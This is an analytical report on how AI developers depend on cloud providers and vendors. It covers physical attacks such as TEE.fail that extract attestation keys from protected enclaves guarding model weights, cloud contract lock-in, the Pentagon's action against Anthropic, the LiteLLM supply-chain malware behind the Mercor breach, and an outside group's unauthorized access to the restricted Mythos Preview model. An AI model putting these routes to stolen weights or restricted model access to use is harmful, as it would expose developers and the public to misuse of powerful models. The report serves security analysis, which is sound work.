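In 2025, academic researchers published three attacks that defeated protected memory using cheap equipment attached to a server's memory hardware. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built the device for one of them, Battering RAM, for less than 50 euros. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed another, WireTap. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the equipment for these two attacks at $50 to $1,000. Both worked on servers with an older type of memory.

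The third attack, TEE.fail, works on current servers with Intel and AMD processors. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports building the equipment from secondhand parts for under $1,000, using skills within a hobbyist's reach. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. The attacker needs both physical access and control of the server's operating system (Schneier on Security, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, 2025). The second requirement is an obstacle for a technician who can open the server but can't log in, though a cloud provider has both kinds of access to its own machines.

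Chuang and colleagues extracted the secret key behind Intel's attestations from a fully updated machine. They could then produce valid attestations for unprotected software and pass Nvidia's check while running work outside an enclave. This undermines the key service in the Pattern Labs and Anthropic design. If the service accepts any genuine Intel chip, an attacker with one compromised chip could obtain the key that decrypts the weights without tampering with the server that normally runs the model.

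The researchers demonstrated the attack on blockchain services and on tools for running AI software, and did not try to take a leading developer's weights. In October, The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used it outside research.

Intel and AMD both responded that their products were never meant to stop such attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) leaves the company's earlier position on physical attacks unchanged. In AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), the company says it doesn't plan to provide mitigations. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change the memory encryption of existing processors with a software update, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that a fix requires new hardware. Intel's earlier protection for personal computers was stronger against physical attacks, but chip makers weakened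 the approach when they expanded protected memory from 512 megabytes to one terabyte for servers.

AMD has sometimes defended against attacks outside its stated threat model. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists updates from December 2025 against a different attack that required physical access. AMD describes these updates as an extra layer of defense.

Operators of protected systems have started checking where a chip is, or accepting only particular chips known to be in secure buildings. *TEE Anchor* notes that guarded data centers are more resistant to physical attacks. These measures help against someone who buys a server and attacks it at home, but not against the company that runs the building. Chuang and colleagues likewise advise: "Users of TEEs must ensure they trust their cloud."

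A dishonest provider might not need physical access. Tom's Hardware reported on Fabricked, a software-only attack that worked every time. It gave a malicious cloud host full access to the memory of protected virtual machines on AMD servers and let the host forge attestations. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes another software attack, which extracted a root secret from an older AMD server chip. AMD treats software flaws like these differently from physical attacks. When researchers found another way for a malicious host to interfere with a protected machine, AMD released the mitigations listed in its *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability*. Until a fix is in place, though, the provider can exploit the flaw, and the developer may have no way to tell.

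### A hardware module for weights

Gekker and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts in industry, government and civil society to rank work on AI security. Confidential computing for weights, code and data ranked fourth in importance. A "tamper-proof secure weight module", which the July 2026 agenda describes as specialized, tamper-resistant hardware to guard weights against theft or misuse, ranked eighth. Neither was in the top six for cost-effectiveness. Irregular's staff helped write both the agenda and the 2025 design, so the two documents are not fully independent support for this approach.

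The agenda lists the module as something for the field to design and build. Banks and cloud companies already keep secret keys in tamper-resistant hardware, but a key is small enough to stay inside the device, which does the few calculations that need it. Weights take up terabytes, and AI chips have to read them continually. A module that released the weights to an ordinary chip would leave them exposed there, so the protection would also have to cover the chips that run the model and the links between them.

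RAND's SL4 and SL5 require an enclave with protections against physical attacks, according to a summary by Pattern Labs and Anthropic. Intel and AMD exclude the physical attacks of 2025 from what their processors are supposed to withstand, so a developer can't claim to meet that requirement with those processors alone. Chuang and colleagues say researchers still need to find a way to restore the stronger memory encryption at server scale. Until someone does, developers have to rely on guards and cameras to protect against these attacks, and the provider usually controls both in a rented data center.

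### Threats that remain

Confidential computing is most useful against people who have only part of the access they need. An administrator who looks through a server's memory, or another customer who breaks out of a virtual machine on the same server, sees encrypted data. Neither can get the key by starting a modified program, because its fingerprint would not match the expected one. This assumes that the developer checks attestations properly, keeps the key service out of the provider's control and requires current security updates.

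Encryption is much weaker against an owner that can take a server to a laboratory. The equipment for the TEE.fail attack costs less than many laptops, so its price wouldn't deter a large company. Stealing the weights would still take more effort than reading them from unencrypted memory, and it would probably require cooperation between people with different jobs, any of whom might report it. Encryption therefore makes the executive-approved espionage that Oliver Habryka described somewhat riskier for the thief, but it doesn't guarantee that the developer's weights are safe.

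Encryption also can't keep a model running. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that a provider's staff can typically still shut down or reconfigure a customer's machines even when they can't see inside them. *PAL*M* (2026), a design for attesting properties of large AI models, excludes such denial of service and physical attacks from its threat model. The developer can stop a provider from starting new copies of the model by withholding the key, but has no technical means of making the provider start one.

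## Cloud contracts and the power to withhold computing

A cloud provider can stop a developer's work by ending a contract, delivering machines late or giving them to another customer. The longer the developer would need to move elsewhere, the more power this gives the provider. Lock-in means that a customer stays with a supplier because leaving would take too much time or money. The contract, the hardware and the shortage of alternatives can all make leaving harder.

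### Microsoft's rights over OpenAI

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI therefore wasn't free to rent from another company when Microsoft ran short of chips. In January 2025 Microsoft accepted a right of first refusal instead, which let it offer new capacity before OpenAI turned to another company.

Microsoft also received a license to OpenAI's technology and a share of its revenue. The license originally excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines roughly as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had built AGI, so OpenAI could in principle deny Microsoft access to its newest models by declaring them AGI.

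The two companies revised these terms in October 2025 and again in April 2026. The October terms in the table come from a joint statement by Microsoft (2025) and OpenAI and from a summary by Pulse 2.0, a business news site. The April terms come from Converge Digest, a trade publication, and from *OpenAI and Microsoft Revise Partnership Terms* (ypyl, 2026), a post on a personal website. Azure is Microsoft's cloud, and an API is the connection that lets other companies' software use a model.

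| | Before October 2025 | October 2025 | Since April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where OpenAI rents computing | Microsoft has first refusal on new capacity | Microsoft gives up first refusal; OpenAI agrees to buy another $250 billion of Azure services | Azure remains the primary cloud |
| Where OpenAI sells | API only on Azure | API only on Azure until AGI; other products on any cloud | Any cloud, but Azure first unless Microsoft can't or won't support the product |
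| Microsoft's license | Exclusive, ending at AGI | Exclusive until AGI; rights to models and products last through 2032 | Non-exclusive until 2032, regardless of AGI |
| Revenue share | OpenAI pays Microsoft | OpenAI pays until an independent panel confirms AGI | OpenAI pays until 2030, up to a cap; Microsoft stops paying OpenAI a share of its Azure sales |

AI Magazine's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn in New Deal* reports a US$38bn cap on Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue. The April announcement did not define "first", according to index.vn, so Azure might get a new model months before other clouds or on the same day. Index.vn also reports that the revision removed the possibility that Microsoft would sue OpenAI over its agreement with Amazon.

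The October revision took away most of Microsoft's power to keep OpenAI from renting computing power elsewhere. Jason Ader, an analyst quoted in Axios' *What to know about OpenAI's new deal with Microsoft* (2025), expected Azure to have to compete for more of OpenAI's work. But OpenAI has promised to spend $250 billion on Azure, and it can't use that money to pay for another company's chips. Microsoft also kept a stake of about 27%, then worth roughly $135 billion, so it would lose a great deal by crippling OpenAI.

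Unlike an ordinary cloud provider, Microsoft has the right to use the OpenAI models on its machines. Under the October agreement, it also kept rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel confirmed AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft therefore legally receives much of what a thief would want from OpenAI. Microsoft may also pursue AGI alone or with other partners, but the agreement limited how much computing it could use if it did so with OpenAI's technology before the panel confirmed AGI.

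The license makes ending the partnership more dangerous for OpenAI than for Microsoft. OpenAI would have to find replacement machines at once, while Microsoft could keep using the technology it had licensed. The April revision makes OpenAI less dependent on Azure for sales, but selling through more clouds may put its model weights on servers owned by more companies.

### The Federal Trade Commission's study

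United States regulators had examined such partnerships before either revision. In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer-protection law, ordered five companies to provide information about three partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google's parent company Alphabet with Anthropic. It issued the orders under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand information for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law. A year later the FTC published its staff's findings, with some passages blacked out. By then the three partnerships had brought in more than $20 billion of investment, according to the agency's technology office.

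The staff found that the deals required developers to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's own cloud. If a provider invests $4 billion and requires the developer to spend $3 billion of it on the provider's services, the developer has only $1 billion of it left to spend elsewhere, even if a rival makes a better offer. The requirement also gives the developer a reason to build its software around the investor's chips, which makes it harder to switch providers later.

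The staff said the partnerships could increase the contractual and technical costs of changing providers. It said more firmly that they give cloud providers "access to sensitive technical and business information" that others may not have. This is better evidence than a press report because the companies had to answer the agency's questions. The staff did not accuse any provider of misusing the information.

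Lina Khan, then the FTC chair, went further than her staff, saying in the agency's press release that such partnerships can create lock-in and deprive start-ups of key inputs. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, agreed with the report only in part, and Commissioner Melissa Holyoak joined him. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs nevertheless expected the incoming Trump administration to look closely at the AI sector, since both Trump and the Republican commissioners favored tougher enforcement against big technology companies.

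The partnerships have changed since the study. Amazon has now invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and promised up to $15 billion more, according to Hindustan Times. Anthropic has also added Microsoft and several smaller cloud providers, so it depends less on any one provider than it did when the FTC sent its orders.

### The terms of Anthropic's contracts

Anthropic's contracts with its largest clouds set minimum payments. Let U be the price of everything Anthropic uses from a provider during the contract and M the minimum it has promised to spend. Its total payment P is then

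P = max(U, M)

For Google, M was at least $114.5 billion in the first public prospectus, in October 2026. Suppose Anthropic was on course to use exactly that much and then found a provider that would do $10 billion of the work for $8 billion. If Anthropic moved that work, it would still owe Google the full $114.5 billion, so its total bill would rise by $8 billion.

CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* describes the exit terms in a confidential draft of the prospectus. The table lists these terms without the amounts, because several of them later rose. It also includes SpaceX's disclosure about its own contracts.

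| Supplier | Period | What happens if Anthropic wants to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Google | April 2026 to July 2033 | It pays the difference between its use and the minimum |
| Amazon | May 2026 to April 2036 | Similar to Google |
| Microsoft | November 2026 to May 2033 | It can cancel only if Microsoft seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix the problem |
| Broadcom (chip leases) | | Neither side can cancel unless the other defaults |
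| SpaceX | May 2026 to May 2029 | Either side can cancel with 90 days' notice |

The contracts that are hardest for Anthropic to leave may also be its safest sources of computing. Broadcom, for example, can't cancel a lease to accept a higher offer from another customer. The SpaceX contracts are easier to leave but less secure. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month, according to SpaceX's prospectus (quoted in Willison, 2026), and either company can end the arrangement with 90 days' notice. This lets Anthropic stop paying for machines it no longer needs, but it also lets SpaceX, which is developing a rival model, take the machines back.

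The arrangement has since grown. Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running, which it expected to happen in December 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. That is about $9.3 billion a quarter, more than half of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's draft described the SpaceX agreements, then worth up to $84.5 billion, as largely cancelable with 90 days' notice. If the same terms cover the larger deal, SpaceX, a direct competitor, could withdraw much of this computing capacity within three months.

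Most of Anthropic's other commitments are firmer. According to AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026), an investor's note, about $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion total at the start of November, or roughly 24%, either depends on conditions not yet met or comes with a right to terminate. About half of the total falls before the end of 2030, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*. Anthropic's income mostly depends on how much customers use Claude, while many of these costs are fixed. Anthropic told investors that slower growth could therefore strain its cash and raise the risk of default, NDTV Profit reported. A default could allow a supplier to cancel a contract that it otherwise couldn't.

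A provider can also put pressure on Anthropic without ending a contract, because the big clouds both run and sell Claude. A Reuters analysis in Business Standard suggests that cloud providers kept about 16 cents of every dollar of these sales in 2025. Anthropic warned that providers could favor their own models in pricing, placement or access to computing. It also said they have "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms", which is similar to the FTC staff's finding about sensitive business information. Business Standard reported that the company thought this knowledge could influence how providers allocate computing.

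Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so these warnings show what Anthropic's lawyers considered possible, not that any provider has cut Anthropic off to help its own model. The contract terms and payments are stronger evidence of dependence. Comparable evidence about OpenAI may come soon. Saini and Wang reported in *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* that OpenAI filed confidentially for a share sale in June 2026 and expects to list by early 2027.

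### Moving a training run

Suppose a developer is halfway through training a model with one trillion weights when its cloud provider gives notice that it will end their contract. The developer has to find enough other machines in one place, copy the unfinished model and its data to them, and make its software work on them.

Copying the model is the easy part of moving a training run elsewhere. A training run regularly saves a checkpoint, a file from which it can resume. With Adam, a common training algorithm, the checkpoint might include a two-byte and a four-byte copy of each weight, plus two four-byte running averages used to adjust it. At 14 bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights would have a 14-terabyte checkpoint, which a connection carrying 100 gigabits a second could move in about 19 minutes.

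The training data may take longer to transfer, especially if it includes images and video. Ten petabytes would take a little over nine days on the same connection. If the old provider charged five cents per gigabyte to take data out, the bill would be $500,000, which is very little compared with the cost of training an advanced model. The developer could avoid this transfer by keeping a second copy of the data elsewhere.

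Changing chips is much harder because programs for Nvidia's chips usually rely on Nvidia's own software, CUDA, while Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips use different tools. Engineers can keep much of the ordinary code, but they have to rewrite the small routines that do the heaviest arithmetic. They also have to divide the model across chips differently, because each type of chip has a different amount of memory and connects to other chips differently.

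The new chips may also produce slightly different results. Computers round numbers, so adding the same list in a different order can give a different total. These differences can build up over many steps, and a software mistake can look like harmless rounding. Before trusting the new system, engineers would want to run part of the training on both kinds of chip and check that the model improves at the same rate.

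A developer avoids most of this work if both clouds have the same Nvidia chips. Anthropic has already done much of it by using Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Nvidia chips, as Interfax's *Anthropic расширит использование решений Google Cloud* reported in 2025. An unnamed source cited in InfoCom's *Συμφωνία δεκάδων δισεκατομμυρίων μεταξύ Anthropic και Google για υποδομή ΤΝ* (2025) said Anthropic therefore gets more for its money than a developer tied to one provider. Training may still be harder to move between clouds than answering users. When Anthropic signed its Amazon agreement in April 2026, it called Amazon's cloud its "primary training and cloud provider for mission-critical workloads".

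Even if its software is portable, a developer that loses its cloud provider needs other machines to run it on. A large training run needs thousands of chips close together, joined by very fast links, so scattered spare machines can't replace them. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic usually books most of its computing 12 to 18 months ahead. If a provider gave 90 days' notice and a replacement took 12 to 18 months to arrive, the developer would be short of machines for 9 to 15 months, which matters more than any difficulty in copying the model.

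A developer can close a gap in computing capacity by paying for spare capacity in advance, moving machines from answering users to training, or buying more at short notice. In the third quarter of 2026, demand for Claude exceeded Anthropic's capacity, and the company had to buy $5 billion of short-term computing at prices well above those in its long-term contracts. That purchase and a $2 billion charge for matching donations contributed to an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit the quarter before. Emergency capacity was therefore available in 2026, at least to a company with more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments.

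### Outages and late data centers

A power failure at a cloud provider's data center on December 26, 2024, took OpenAI's ChatGPT, video tool Sora and API down for hours. OpenAI had copies of its databases in other regions, but they were of limited use because, it reported, switching to them required manual work by the provider.

On October 20, 2025, a software fault in Amazon's northern Virginia cloud region caused a wider outage that took down many websites and apps at once, including the AI search service Perplexity. The fault began in the system that tells other programs where to find one of Amazon's databases, which shows how a minor component can stop customers whose own machines are working properly.

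These outages mainly hurt people trying to use AI services. A short interruption does less damage to training because the run can resume from its last checkpoint. The work lost in a sudden stop averages half the interval between checkpoints, plus the time needed to restart. A run that saves a checkpoint every two hours would lose about an hour of work.

Construction delays can hold up an AI developer for months. In November 2025 the cloud company CoreWeave lowered its revenue forecast because an outside builder had fallen behind on a data center. The Wall Street Journal later identified a delayed site in Denton, Texas, that CoreWeave was preparing for OpenAI. OpenAI was therefore waiting for a project run by one of CoreWeave's suppliers, and it had no direct contract that let it control the work.

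Anthropic described similar risks to investors in 2026. The Standard reported its warning that partners might fail to raise the money for the chips they had promised. Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές* adds that Anthropic's other facilities might be unable to make up for the loss of a large site. Because a big training run needs fast links, a developer has to concentrate it in one place, and so has more to lose if that site fails.

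### The Pentagon's action against Anthropic

In 2026 the United States government nearly put Anthropic's access to all of its largest cloud providers in doubt at once. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On February 27, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced they would remove the company from the federal supply chain. Hegseth also said that no company doing business with the military could do any commercial business with Anthropic.

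Amazon, Google and Microsoft share a Pentagon cloud program worth up to $9 billion with Oracle, and SpaceX is also a major defense contractor. If Hegseth's statement had taken effect as written, each would have had to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Spreading work among them would not have protected Anthropic, because they all had the Pentagon as a customer.

The formal orders were narrower. Hegseth signed a determination on March 3 under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and the department's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Contractors could no longer use those products in their work for the department, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. A cloud company could therefore still host Claude for a bank, but its engineers couldn't use Claude to write software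 for a military contract. A company that uses the same software for its military and commercial clouds would find the order harder to obey, since it might have to keep Claude out of the work on both.

The cloud companies kept selling Claude after the March order. Amazon signed its $110 billion agreement with Anthropic in April, and SpaceX began renting computing power to Anthropic in May.

Anthropic challenged the Pentagon in two courts because the department had acted under two laws. On August 27, a federal district judge in California set aside the designation made under one of them. That law covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and the judge found that it did not cover a company enforcing its usage restrictions in good faith. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judge also found the Pentagon had illegally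 punished Anthropic for its criticism.

On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, ruling for the Pentagon by two votes to one. The 2018 law refers to "any person" who might manipulate a product, and the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks could count as manipulation, whatever Anthropic's motives. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might change Claude to refuse work that the department considered necessary and authorized by contract.

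The ruling let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work but did not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government, ETV Bharat reported. It also did not require cloud companies to stop renting computing to Anthropic or selling Claude to commercial customers. Anthropic said it disagreed with the decision and was considering further review.

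## The Mercor breach and the unauthorized use of Claude Mythos Preview

A data vendor often knows what a developer is trying to teach its next model, although unlike a cloud provider it usually doesn't hold the developer's finished model. In March 2026 an intruder got into the systems of Mercor, a vendor whose customers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Two weeks later a small group began using Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had kept from general release because of its skill at hacking. The group reportedly used information from the Mercor leak to help find the model.

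### The malicious versions of LiteLLM

The attack on Mercor began in LiteLLM, a free, open-source tool that Mercor hadn't written. LiteLLM lets a program send requests to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies in a single format. Programmers install it from PyPI, the public index of Python software.

LiteLLM's developers used a security scanner called Trivy to check their code. A hacking group known as TeamPCP had compromised Trivy, and LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) names this as the likely origin of the attack. The attacker used stolen credentials to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI. The public source code did not contain the malicious changes, so customers could not have found them by reading it.

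The malicious code searched each machine for passwords, keys to cloud accounts and other credentials, then sent them to a server whose name resembled LiteLLM's. In one of the two versions, it ran whenever any Python program started. This was a supply-chain attack with several stages, in which a flaw at Trivy harmed companies that had never used Trivy. Credentials from those companies could let the attackers tamper with more software.

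Reports differ on when LiteLLM was compromised. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) and the first lawsuit against Mercor give March 27, while LiteLLM's own post gives a start time of 10:39 UTC on March 24. The later date probably comes from a second attack in the same campaign. According to Datadog Security Labs, TeamPCP attacked PyPI on both March 24 and March 27, compromising LiteLLM and a telephone software package called telnyx. March 24 also fits Mercor's account that an intruder was in its systems from that day.

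Sources also disagree about how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes, and many news reports repeat this. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes, including 1 hour and 19 minutes before anyone reported a problem. PyPI, which removed the files, counted more than 119,000 downloads. Over 40 minutes, that would be almost 3,000 downloads a minute, but all versions of LiteLLM together average only about 1,700. Over the longer period, it is about 780 a minute, a little under half the average, which fits PyPI's estimate that 40% to 50% of installations take the newest version. Downloads on a busy weekday could be well above average, so this comparison isn't conclusive, but PyPI's figure is more credible.

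Companies can protect themselves from this kind of attack by specifying the exact version of each tool they install. LiteLLM says its official packaged version did this and that people using it were safe. PyPI also recommends a "cooldown", in which a company refuses new versions until they reach a set age, such as three days. That would have blocked both malicious versions, which PyPI removed within three hours. But a cooldown can delay urgent security fixes unless the company exempts them. Mercor says it has since audited all the outside software it depends on, but does not say whether it now uses either precaution.

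### What Mercor confirmed and what the attackers claimed

Smalley reported in *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack* that Mercor confirmed the incident on April 1. The company said it was one of thousands affected. It gave more detail on June 25 in a letter to the experts whose data had leaked. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) says the malware let an intruder into some of the company's systems between March 24 and March 30, and that the intruder downloaded data.

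Mercor also says in the notice that it "quickly detected and blocked" the activity. But by Mercor's own dates, the intruder may have had access for six days after PyPI removed the malicious files. Removing the files did not disable credentials the attackers had already stolen. LiteLLM had posted a public warning by March 25 and told users to replace every credential on an affected machine.

Lapsus$, an older extortion gang, later claimed to have Mercor's data. It wasn't clear how the gang had obtained it, though security researchers thought TeamPCP had begun working with Lapsus$ (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). The table separates Mercor's statements from claims by the attackers and by people suing the company.

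| | Mercor | Attackers and plaintiffs |
|---|---|---|
| Amount taken | Gives no figure | Up to about 4 terabytes |
| Source code | Doesn't mention it | 939 gigabytes |
| Video interviews and identity documents | Doesn't mention them | About 3 terabytes |
| Personal data | Sensitive data of a "very limited subset" of nearly five million experts | A 211-gigabyte user database; more than 40,000 people affected |
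| Customers' information | "Very limited" impact | Samples that appeared to include internal messages and support tickets |

The Next Web wrote that Mercor itself had found that the breach exposed about four terabytes, but attributed the breakdown of that data to court filings and the hackers. Neither of Mercor's June statements gives an amount. Lapsus$ published samples, so it probably had some real data, but the samples don't confirm the total. An extortion gang can demand more money if the theft sounds larger, and Mercor has reason to minimize it because it faces lawsuits and could lose customers.

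The two sides may not disagree much about personal data. If 40,000 people were affected, they would be less than 1% of Mercor's nearly five million experts, and a company could call that a very limited subset. The missing information about customers matters more for AI developers. Nolan described unconfirmed reports that the attackers had obtained customers' datasets and details of their secret projects.

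Mercor (2026) says its experts work on many customers' own platforms. A developer with this arrangement would have kept much of its material off the machines the intruder reached. Mercor also says it gave each customer the findings about that customer, so OpenAI and Anthropic probably know far more about their own exposure than the public does.

### Why labeling instructions may matter more than personal data

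The Mercor breach might have exposed AI developers' criteria for selecting data, their labeling instructions and their training strategies, according to The Next Web, which drew on reporting by Wired. Developers have more to lose from a leak of these methods than from a leak of contractors' Social Security numbers, which mostly harms the contractors.

Labeling instructions tell a vendor's workers what counts as a good answer. A developer that wants better medical advice from its model might tell doctors to deduct three points for missing a dangerous drug interaction and one point for unclear wording. It may have settled on those numbers only after training with earlier versions of the instructions led the model to list every conceivable danger. Stealing the instructions would help a rival more than stealing a thousand graded answers, because the rival could hire its own doctors and produce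 as many graded answers as it liked, without repeating the developer's mistakes.

Selection criteria can save a rival computing as well as labor. Suppose a model attempts each training task eight times, every attempt either passes or fails, and the algorithm learns by comparing the attempts. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the scores give it nothing to compare. If each attempt passes with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of a useful mixture is

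1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

This is about 99% when p is 0.5, but about 8% when p is 0.01. A developer with a good rule for picking tasks of the right difficulty therefore wastes much less computing power, as would anyone who stole the rule.

Instructions can also help people who want to misuse a model. If the instructions explain which questions about dangerous chemicals a model should refuse, a reader can look for harmful questions that fall just outside the rule.

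No public evidence shows that a rival gained anything from the Mercor breach. The Next Web reported that Lapsus$ was auctioning the data, but didn't identify a buyer. A gain would also be hard to detect from outside. A competitor whose model suddenly improved at medicine might have used stolen instructions, but it might also have hired better doctors or developed a similar scoring system itself.

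### How customers and contractors responded

By early April, Meta had paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, according to a Wired report cited in TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026). The Next Web noted that Meta had said nothing publicly. OpenAI said it was investigating but kept its projects with Mercor running. Anthropic had not yet commented on its own exposure.

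Meta later ended its relationship with Mercor. According to Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*, Meta said it made the decision as part of its security review after the breach. The decision is hard to reconcile with Mercor's claim on June 25 that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it over the previous few months. Mercor may not consider Meta a frontier lab, or may have meant only its remaining customers.

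Contractors sued almost immediately. Lisa Gill of Hawaii filed a proposed class action in federal court in California on April 1, the day Mercor confirmed the breach. She alleged that poor security had exposed more than 40,000 people to identity theft. *Mercor Data Breach*, a page by the law firm Hausfeld, describes another suit that the firm filed on April 21.

Some of the lawsuits also concern Mercor's ordinary business. Teiss reports allegations that the company monitored contractors, shared their data with clients and used recordings of their interviews to train AI without telling them clearly. Mercor denies the allegations, calls them speculative and says it complies with the law. If a court accepted the allegations, developers might have to ask how Mercor obtained some of the material it sold them.

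### Mercor's revenue after the breach

Mercor grossed $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to documents described in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. About 91% of this came from companies that make foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like Claude. Mercor told potential investors that its top customers included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

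Mercor announced on November 10 that it had raised $750 million at a $20 billion valuation, CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026) reported. Investors had valued it at about $10 billion in October 2025. NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each* (2026) quotes chief executive Brendan Foody saying that gross sales reached $250 million in the latest month. They averaged about $102 million a month in the first half of the year.

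These figures suggest that Mercor's customers, taken together, did not take their business elsewhere after the breach. The first-half revenue alone is weak evidence of this, because nearly half of that period came before the breach. The November sales figure is better evidence, but it comes from Foody and includes sales to many new customers. He said Mercor had more than 100 customers, over twice as many as a year earlier, so an old customer could have cut its orders without this showing in the total.

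The figures also don't show why customers stayed. OpenAI and Anthropic may have learned from Mercor's investigation that they had lost little, or they may have needed Mercor's experts too much to leave. Mercor might have grown even faster without the breach, especially if it had kept Meta as a customer.

Hornstein points out in *Venture’s AI Fever Goes Nuclear* that Mercor depends on a few large AI companies and that its business is at risk if any of them switches to a rival. Any of these customers could stay with Mercor but demand stricter security, and the right to inspect it, as a condition of its next order. The public doesn't know whether any of them did.

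### How a group gained access to Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, with Project Glasswing, a program that gave selected organizations access so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. In Anthropic's tests, the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws and written working programs to exploit some of them. Anthropic therefore limited access to 12 launch partners, including itself, and about 40 other organizations.

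A group that met in a private online forum to collect information about unreleased AI models began using Mythos Preview that same day. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported this on April 21, citing documents and one unnamed person familiar with the matter. The group also gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026). The demonstration is strong evidence that the group had access, but the account of how it got in depends more on what people told Bloomberg.

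By that account, one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor and already had some access. The group then used knowledge of how Anthropic had set up earlier models to guess where to find this one. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) traces that knowledge to the Mercor breach, and The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* also reports that the group combined the contractor's access with leaked Mercor information.

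Anthropic has not publicly confirmed the connection to Mercor. If the connection is real, the leak included at least some information about a customer's systems. That doesn't contradict Mercor's description of a "very limited" impact, because a single line in a database can be useful to someone who already has a contractor's account.

Anthropic said it was "investigating a report claiming unauthorised access" through one of its vendors' environments. It had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or spread beyond that vendor. Anthropic didn't name the vendor, so the contractor may not have worked through Mercor.

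The group used Mythos Preview regularly from April 7 until at least April 21, when Bloomberg reported the incident and said the group still had access. The group reportedly avoided cyberattacks and used the model for harmless tasks, out of curiosity. In its statement, Anthropic referred to a report of access and didn't say that its own monitoring had found the group. Anthropic may have noticed earlier and kept quiet, but the public learned of the incident from journalists.

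Jungco wrote in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* that Anthropic's investigation was ongoing and the full extent of the access was unclear. The April reports do not give the date the use ended.

David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Fortune that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the selected companies probably had access. With that many people, a leak is likely even if each person poses little risk. If 3,000 people each have an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of sharing access improperly, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. But the reported leak came through a contractor working for Anthropic, so a shorter list of Glasswing partners might not have prevented it. Lindner also said that China must already have had access to the model, but the only evidence he offered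 was that an online forum had gained it.

### What the developers could see and control

No developer has published its contract with Mercor, so much of the following table is inference from how such arrangements normally work.

| Stage | What developers could see | What developers could control |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious LiteLLM versions | The same public warnings as everyone else | Their own installations, and Mercor's only through contract terms |
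| Intrusion at Mercor | Whatever Mercor told them | Any credentials they had given Mercor, which they could cancel |
| Leak of customers' information | Mercor's findings about their own data | How much they had sent Mercor beforehand, and whether the work took place on their own platforms |
| Use of Mythos Preview | Anthropic could probably see requests to the model, but not who was typing them | Anthropic could decide which accounts worked and shut them off |

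Meta's pause came too late to protect the data Mercor already held. By continuing, OpenAI risked losing more data if Mercor's systems were still unsafe, but stopping would not have recovered any data the intruder had copied. Both companies could have limited the damage most effectively before the breach, when they chose what to send Mercor.

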